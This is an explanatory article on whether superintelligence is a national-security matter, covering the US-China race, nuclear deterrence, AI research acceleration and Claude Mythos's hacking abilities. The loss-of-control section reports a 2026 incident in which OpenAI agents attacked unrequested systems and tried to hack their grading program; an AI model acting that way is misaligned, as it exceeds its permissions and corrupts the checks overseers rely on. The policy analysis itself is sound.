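# Superintelligence as a National-Security Matter and the Case for US Leadership in Frontier AI

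## What does it mean to call superintelligence a national-security matter?

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but since about 2024 some writers, AI executives and American officials have argued that it would give its owner power comparable to that of nuclear weapons. They say the United States must therefore build it before China does, and that American AI companies should put this goal ahead of their others. Safety researchers and policy analysts dispute nearly every part of that argument. The dispute affects which chips American firms may sell abroad, how fast companies train new models and what the US government is willing to negotiate with China.

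As of December 2026, AI systems work through long tasks on their own, help to build their successors and write most of the code at major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto says he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have moved further ahead of the rest. He cites the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, as his best evidence.

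### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI could do an accountant's job one day and a patent lawyer's the next. Superintelligence would be much more capable than that, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

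Writers do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a national effort to reach AGI. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the commission had in mind systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is much closer to superintelligence, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive does not apply to the systems the commission described. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 has since made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general. A federal document that uses the phrase may now mean an ordinary chatbot.

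Frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, together with the companies that train it. These companies are private, and the government does not match their spending. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion in federal funding for non-defense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Physicists built the atomic bomb on the government's payroll, but anyone who wants to steer superintelligence for national ends has to persuade or compel a handful of private firms.

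Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and in practice having it means owning many specialised chips. As of May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's clusters of these chips and China had 15 percent. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are data, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, though they still need compute to run it. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, devotes so much of Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, to the fear that China will steal an AI able to do AI research.

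Chips are harder to steal in bulk than files, which makes them a natural target for export controls, legal limits on selling technology abroad. The best-known American controls date from October 2022 and are set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They require a licence to ship controlled equipment to a Chinese-owned factory making advanced logic chips, and officials refuse by default. The bureau gave mostly military reasons. It said China was using such chips for weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions and autonomous systems, as well as for human rights abuses.

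An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. The copies would nominally supply the labour of a million researchers working around the clock. Research would not go a million times faster, because experiments take chips and time, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The better AI built by the end of that year would then do the next round of research.

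Hendrycks et al. mean research that AI carries out with no human involvement, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. The gap between the two has been narrowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He runs one of the companies concerned, so he is well placed to know, though outsiders cannot see most of his evidence.

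A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, even if they resist. The United States lacked such a lead even from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons but still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the test is whether a rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that wrecked a rival's power grid would not meet this test, however severe the damage, because the rival could still fire its missiles. An AI that pinpointed every hidden submarine and mobile launcher might take away that last defence, leaving the rival dependent on its enemy's goodwill.

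### How the argument took shape

Governments were calling AI a strategic technology well before superintelligence entered the official vocabulary.

- July 2017: China's State Council set out to make the country the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030 and tied AI to national security, in a plan available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).
- 2021: For the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".
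- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, in which he argued that superintelligence would bring military dominance and that "the United States must win".
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, its top recommendation to Congress.
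- March 2025: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which they predicted that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI.
- July 2025: The Trump administration released an AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race", with American dominance in AI as a foundation of national security, as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described it.
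- September 2026: Amodei called for a slowdown, the heads of several rival companies backed him, and President Donald Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins", as told in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, appears twice in this list. The letter he signed in 2021 is about disinformation, hacking and cheap armed drones, and its call to beat China does not depend on superintelligence. Four years later he put his name to a warning that a grab for superintelligence could provoke an attack. The two positions are compatible, since a country can compete hard in AI without trying to gain a monopoly on it. But they are part of different arguments, and people who cite the 2021 commission in support of a race to superintelligence are stretching its argument.

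### Three meanings of "national security"

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Security here means having more economic and military power than other states. If AI agents can do the work of skilled people, then a country with enough chips can turn money directly into labour, and population matters less than it used to. That labour could also be used for weapons research, which would improve every branch of the armed forces at once.

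Other people who use the phrase are thinking of terrorists and rogue states. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The fear is that AI will give such groups the expertise they lack, such as how to design a pathogen or break into a power grid's control systems. In one of their examples, hackers make enough digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes to cause surges that could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues believe attackers would keep the advantage in both biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure, because cures take time to develop and old infrastructure often goes unpatched for years. Others reply that wide access to AI would strengthen defenders too.

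Being ahead of China does little to reduce this danger. The danger depends on how far the dangerous abilities spread, and on that issue China's interests are much the same as America's. Aschenbrenner's concern here is North Korea, which already has a bioweapons programme, by American assessments. He suspects that the programme is limited mainly by the small number of top scientists available to it, a constraint that stolen model weights could remove.

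The AI itself can also be the threat. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, and it can happen without a foreign enemy. It might happen slowly, as the economy and the military become so dependent on AI that nobody dares switch it off. Someone might release a dangerous agent on purpose. Or automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the likely result if anyone starts a full-speed intelligence explosion with current methods. This is the least understood of the dangers, but it is no longer purely hypothetical. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but he worries about what a more capable swarm with the same faults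 would do.

These meanings lead to different policies. Suppose a company wants to hold back a new model for six months of safety tests. Someone who thinks of security as relative power would see the delay as six months of lost lead, while someone worried about loss of control would want the delay. Most measures divide people in this way, but a few suit everyone. Guarding model weights, for example, keeps them from Chinese intelligence, terrorists and anyone reckless enough to run them without safeguards. Calling superintelligence a national-security matter therefore doesn't settle whether the United States should speed up or slow down, and both sides of the September 2026 dispute could use the phrase to support their position.

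### The case as a chain

Situational Awareness remains the fullest statement of the case for American leadership. Its argument comes down to four claims, each of which leans on the ones before it:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. It would be militarily decisive, to a degree that Aschenbrenner compares only with nuclear weapons.
3. The United States should have it first, because an authoritarian government could use it to conquer others and to make its rule at home permanent.
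4. Companies and the government should act accordingly, which for Aschenbrenner means that laboratories lock down their secrets, build their computing clusters in America and work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

Segal reports that many leaders of frontier companies expect performance to keep improving at a predictable rate as models, data and compute grow. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, but he adds that it "is not a given" and that progress may need new breakthroughs. Academic and industry researchers used to be far more cautious. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated an even chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

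The survey deserves little weight by now. Its respondents answered before AI wrote most of the code at the companies that build it. The survey also asked about something closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and the gap between the two depends on whether an intelligence explosion happens, which nobody has observed from start to finish. The remaining claim, that superintelligence may arrive by 2030, is hard to reject in December 2026, but people sometimes use it to justify too much. A modest chance of superintelligence by 2030 is reason enough to prepare. It is a weaker reason to run a serious risk of war or of losing control to get there first, because if the technology is decades away, the country will have run that risk for nothing.

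Critics dispute different steps in the argument. The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military claim. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, faulted the 2024 commission for calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence could be decisive, and conclude that no rival would therefore let America build it unopposed. Rendall and colleagues object to the race itself because the United States might lose it, it might start a war, and it might end with AI in charge instead of either country. Amodei wants America to keep its lead but denies that this requires developing AI as fast as possible.

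A person can also doubt the first steps in the chain of claims and still accept the conclusion. Segal is unsure that superintelligence is coming but still wants Washington to protect the American lead and work closely with the companies, for the ordinary reasons that states want to be good at important technologies. Refuting the first two claims would therefore remove the case for emergency measures, but many people would still favour American leadership in AI. If superintelligence is not militarily decisive, a country that gets it a year late loses money and influence, as countries that fall behind in technology usually do, but keeps its independence.

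## Would superintelligence be as decisive as nuclear weapons?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner pictures superintelligence as a workforce of billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human, inventing new technology day and night. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise call it a way to speed up all later military innovation. Whether it would be decisive depends on how much it would speed up weapons research and whether the new weapons could overcome a rival's nuclear forces.

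### From automated research to better weapons

Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles in a couple more, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He adds that once somebody solved robotics, machines would also build what the researchers designed. The economy could then grow by tens of percent a year and produce billions of drones, so the leading country would have more weapons as well as better ones.

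Aschenbrenner's evidence that a large technological gap wins wars is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and at least matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. Its army also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times the defenders' manpower to dislodge an entrenched army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years, though little of the coalition's technology was exotic. It had guided bombs, early stealth, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

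The example shows that better conventional weapons can make numbers almost irrelevant. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it isn't evidence about a war against a country that has them. The coalition's advantage also came from equipment that its armies already owned and had trained with. If an AI designed a better tank sight, the sight would still have to be built and installed, and crews would have to train with it.

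Whether a lead of a few years in AI becomes a lead of a few decades in weapons depends mostly on how much research speeds up. If the follower goes through the same acceleration later, the gap between the two is roughly the leader's head start multiplied by the speedup. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup. At that pace, a head start of two to three years becomes a gap of 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, and the Gulf War comparison holds. A one-year head start becomes a gap of only ten years. If research merely doubles in speed, a one-year head start becomes a two-year gap, which armies routinely tolerate.

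Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) relays a scenario in which AI speeds up undersea sensing tenfold. In that scenario, the world would have technology by 2040 that nobody had expected before the end of the century. The last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class nuclear submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. A navy could therefore find that its newest submarines were easy to track before it had finished building them.

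James Fearon points out that ideas are easier to speed up than factories ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). A country with a brilliant plan for a drone swarm still has to build production lines, and its army then has to learn to use the swarm. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions that people disagree about. Aschenbrenner grants that friction could slow things down, but he thinks older militaries would still fall hopelessly behind within years. RAND's Jim Mitre sides with Fearon. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that adopting a technology well has mattered more in the history of military innovation than inventing it first.

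Aschenbrenner also makes a version of the claim in which a lead of a few months is enough and factories are mostly unnecessary. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. The first superintelligences might then win with the abilities they already had, above all hacking, which could shut down a rival's armed forces before anyone had built a new generation of weapons. This version requires AI research to progress extremely fast and AI to be extremely good at hacking. As of 2026, there is evidence on both.

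### Does a small lead grow?

The best evidence on the speed of AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff interviews, training and compute data, and results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

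Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had answered hastily and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual staff, who still have to wait for experiments to run however fast they write code.

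METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

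Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He evidently thinks that rivals could copy the speed-up if they knew how, so a lead that depends on keeping its causes secret may not last long.

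In its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, however, Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research and rated the risk of one as low for now. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), published by the technology site iXBT, AI had written more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to edit them. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

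DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, although the two indexes are not the same. DeepMind reported no acceleration because the difference was not statistically significant. The difference could be due to chance or to a real speed-up that was too small or too recent to show clearly. The company attributed Argon's own above-trend score to more investment and compute. The report also relied on a survey of just 12 senior staff, and Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that many of its scores were impossible to interpret.

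By the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting the faster pace of its models to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports the remark, from an interview with the Financial Times. An interview is weaker evidence than a set of tests, especially when the executive is trying to catch up with two rivals, but the remark does suggest that the October report shouldn't be read as a settled "no".

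So at one company, at least, AI is speeding up AI research by a factor much closer to two than to ten. At that rate, a six-month lead gives as much of an advantage as a one-year lead used to. This is well short of the speedup the Gulf War comparison requires, and progress in weapons may be far slower than progress in AI. The factor may keep rising. iXBT reports that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind interviewed by the firm Gladstone AI expect full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months.

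Even then, faster progress would not necessarily lengthen a lead. If the follower gets the same speed-up six months later, it stays six months behind, although more progress happens in those six months. The lead grows only if the leader has something the follower can't get, which might be unreleased models that it uses for its own research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's speed-up came from such models, whose training runs ended between July and October. But some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

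### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" for a military lead that leaves a rival's nuclear deterrent intact and "strategic monopoly" for one that removes it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that much of the value of winning an AI race depends on which of these is possible. A country with superintelligence still couldn't impose its will on a major nuclear power if deterrence survived, but it could do more or less what it liked if deterrence failed. In a scenario from a Lawfare essay, the winner threatens to annihilate other nations unless they pay tribute.

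Aschenbrenner thinks a strategic monopoly is likely. He argues that better sensors and analysis could locate even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could cross a border unnoticed and sabotage nuclear forces from within. Missile defence could become good enough to stop any missiles the target still managed to fire. An AI might also find a method nobody has thought of, he adds, such as switching the weapons off remotely.

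Fearon argues that nuclear weapons made the size of a state's army or economy matter much less, because they let it destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, and its economy is minuscule, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful protector. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that has lost on the battlefield can still bid, and it may care more about the outcome than its opponent does. An economic boom produced by AI, however large, would not change this. To do so, AI would have to let a country destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

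To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker must find the opponent's nuclear weapons and then hit submarines, launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps have to work on the first attempt, since nobody can rehearse the attack on a real opponent. If there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per target it rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. A superintelligence might improve the odds for each target, but Fearon doubts that it could ever know those odds, because no real data on such an attack exist.

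The defender can also make the job harder, for example with cheap decoys. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy ships. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find well-hidden forces may be too hard for any possible computer. The drones would also all have to stay hidden until the last moment, because a government that discovered them would have strong reason to disperse or use its weapons.

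Hacking looks quicker, but its effects on nuclear forces would probably be temporary. An attacker who disabled a country's command system would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored it. Nuclear states already keep much of their command equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. They could also protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and codes printed on paper. The only threat Fearon can't answer is an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, and he thinks nuclear war might not be among the top five problems in such a world.

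Aschenbrenner illustrates the potential of missile defence with an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles. The remaining 1 percent is about three missiles, which a country can survive if they carry conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could kill more people than most wars. He expects robot factories to supply thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, which would help. Fearon replies that attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia, for example, has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

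The weak point in Fearon's case is whether governments would respond in time. Most of his countermeasures are available in principle, but governments would have to notice the threat, pay for the equipment and deploy it. He expects them to do so because nuclear states have always reacted to threats against their deterrents, though they have never faced a rival whose research ran ten times as fast as theirs. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Military planners have considered such strikes for decades, even without superintelligence.

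Another objection is that nobody can set limits on a mind much better than ours. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, there would be no defence against it, but racing to build it first would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do. For instance, it could not predict a general's coin toss, because it would lack the necessary information.

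Fearon's argument is more convincing over the short term. An attacker would need near-certainty of success, and a head start of months, or even a year or two, seems unlikely to provide it against a country with well-hidden forces. His countermeasures look much less dependable over a decade in which one side's research runs many times faster than the other's. This matters for policy because Aschenbrenner's case for urgency depends on a quick and total victory. The slower danger leaves time to respond, including by hiding weapons better.

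A leader in AI could still gain a good deal below the nuclear level. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could cripple its enemy's military networks while protecting its own would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. He guesses that AI will mostly favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance. But Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so fear of a first strike might lead one of them to launch a preventive attack, even if that first strike could never work.

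### What Claude Mythos can do

In his Senate testimony, Mitre used the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that suddenly gives its owner a decisive first-mover advantage. His example was an AI so good at breaking into computer systems that its first attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

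Anthropic produced a small-scale version of this problem about a year later. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws over a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, an effort to repair important software before attackers could exploit it. It also committed $100 million in usage credits to the work.

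The restriction had more to do with what the model could do with flaws than with how many it found. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine these into a complete operation. Planning and carrying out such an operation is a much greater achievement than finding a flaw.

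In its own tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully control, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved another simulation, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10.

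These networks were easy targets by military standards because they were small and the model started with access to them. As The Decoder points out, nobody was monitoring or defending them either, so the scores don't measure how Mythos would do against a well-protected system. A nuclear command system cut off from outside networks would be a different kind of target.

The monopoly was also brief. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview. By June, sceptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had treated the ability as too dangerous for general release, but a competitor had something close to it within about two months at most. This shows that a sudden jump in a dangerous skill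 need not give anyone a lasting advantage, though it doesn't show how fast China could catch up, since both companies are American.

The results nevertheless support part of the case for superintelligence as a source of military power. In about a year, models went from failing every expert hacking exercise to succeeding at most of them. This came with a general improvement in the model's ability to understand and change software, so a company trying to build a better coding model may also create a weapon-like capability. Defenders can use the same skill, which is why Anthropic gave them a head start. Being ahead gives the leader some protection if it repairs its own systems first, even if it never attacks anyone. The tests point towards subnuclear dominance, though even that would require results against defended networks, and they offer no support for a strategic monopoly.

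### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI and nuclear weapons are quite different, but both could cause mass destruction and both depend on a scarce physical input. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI similarly depends on advanced chips.

Companies build frontier AI mainly to sell it to customers such as hospitals and banks, which have no use for a nuclear warhead. The leader in AI could therefore grow rich from the same technology that armed it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how superintelligence might raise industrial productivity enough to change the international distribution of power without any new weapon. Civilian use also makes limits on AI harder to enforce. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection edited by Mitre and others, observe that nuclear technology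 occupies a narrow niche and has visible facilities, while military and civilian AI are often the same. An inspector checking for military AI would have to look through a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

Superintelligence would also be far easier to copy than the bomb. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who stole a model's weights could run the model without having to train it, so superintelligence could spread much faster than the bomb did unless its owner guarded the weights extremely well. The shortage of chips would still limit how many copies the thief could run, so the original owner might be able to run more copies of the same model.

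During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles and bombers reasonably well. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are often imprecise. Chips can be counted, but their number is a poor guide to the quality of the models that run on them. A war could start because two governments looked at the same evidence and each concluded that it would win.

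The effects of a nuclear weapon are also easy to see. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, and later tests revealed which countries had one. An AI company, by contrast, can keep its best model private, and METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce an estimate with a wide margin of error. This makes it harder to threaten other countries with AI. A government that demonstrates a cyberweapon helps its enemy repair the flaw the weapon exploits, but if it keeps the weapon secret, the enemy may not believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

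Nuclear weapons had a clear threshold as well. Once the first test produced a nuclear explosion in July 1945, the United States had the bomb. AI has improved unevenly, and a model can change a great deal between versions. Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on the British simulation without a new model release. Sarah Kreps writes in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how close their rivals are. There might never be a day when everyone agrees that only one country has superintelligence.

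A warhead has no goals of its own. Its owner has to worry about accidents and unauthorised launches, but not that it will resist being dismantled. Mitre lists an AI that acts beyond human control as a separate national-security problem. If that happened with superintelligence, the country that built it first would not have gained a weapon, because its government could not direct the AI's power.

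## Why do advocates want the United States to be first?

Advocates of American leadership think that if a government could build a superintelligence and keep it under control, it would matter enormously which government did so. They fear that a dictatorship with superintelligence could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent. It would need a decisive military advantage only to dominate other countries, because a government can police its own citizens without being able to defeat a foreign army.

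### How a dictatorship could become permanent

Every dictator so far has needed other people to read citizens' letters, make arrests and, if ordered, shoot into crowds. In Leipzig in October 1989, armed East German police stood ready to break up a march of about 70,000 people but let it pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would free dictators from this dependence. Millions of robots could do the policing, and AI systems could check every citizen for dissent, using lie detection that hardly anyone could fool. The army and the police would perfectly obey one leader, who would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. Past dictatorships all eventually ended, but Aschenbrenner thinks one with these tools could last indefinitely.

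Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same weakness, which is that autocracies need human enforcers and most people will refuse to be cruel beyond some point. He thinks powerful AI could break into almost any computer, understand the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He also thinks an AI companion that had known someone for years could persuade them to accept the official ideology.

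Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, is the closest existing example of automated repression. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, state security agencies there use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. So AI already makes repression easier. But Xinjiang still has many human police, and no regime is yet known to have managed without them.

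"Permanent" may be too strong a word. The robots would have to be reliably obedient, which no developer can promise today. Dictators also die, and an obedient army doesn't settle who will control it next. Anyone who can change the robots' instructions can stage a coup, so the ruler would still have to trust a few engineers. The prospect is still worrying, because enforcers' refusal to obey seems to be one of the main ways out of a dictatorship, and without it such regimes would probably last much longer than they do now.

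Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. He wants people to be able to experiment, compete and correct their mistakes, whereas a party with superintelligence could make its own idea of the truth permanent, right or wrong. His case doesn't depend on Americans having better values, so someone who thinks poorly of American values could accept it. But the same reasoning would make it objectionable for an American government to use superintelligence to put itself beyond correction, and Aschenbrenner accepts that anyone who held such power would be terribly tempted to use it.

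It is also an odd argument for a monopoly, since competition and experiment normally require more than one independent power. Amodei worries that if several countries had superintelligence and kept each other in check, the world might split into spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No power could conquer the others, but each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with. He also doubts that the balance would last, because the leading country could use its AI to build better AI.

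### What advocates would do with a lead

Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to develop superintelligence under American leadership. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in Situational Awareness, he suggests modeling it on the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and NATO allies for their industry. A lead of about two years would leave time for safety work and then for a settlement with China. Other countries, including dictatorships, would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that the coalition wouldn't attack them with superintelligence. In return they would give up building their own and accept limits on uses with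 military potential.

Amodei's plan has changed over time. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. Democracies would secure the AI supply chain, deny chips to adversaries and build overwhelming military strength. They would then offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries that supported their efforts to promote democracy, until their worst adversaries were isolated enough to accept the same bargain. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top as they were when the Soviet Union fell. The physicist Max Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and he thinks it goes against America's security interests.

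Even in 2024 Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. He wanted democracies to supply people under dictatorships with information and AI that their rulers couldn't block. One of his examples was a pocket AI version, for everyone, of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

By January 2026 he was writing at length about how the winners might abuse AI. He ranked the possible abusers by how much they worried him. The Chinese Communist Party came first and democracies with advanced AI came second, ahead of other undemocratic states with large data centres and of AI companies, including his own. He compared democracies to an immune system, which the body needs for protection but which can also attack it.

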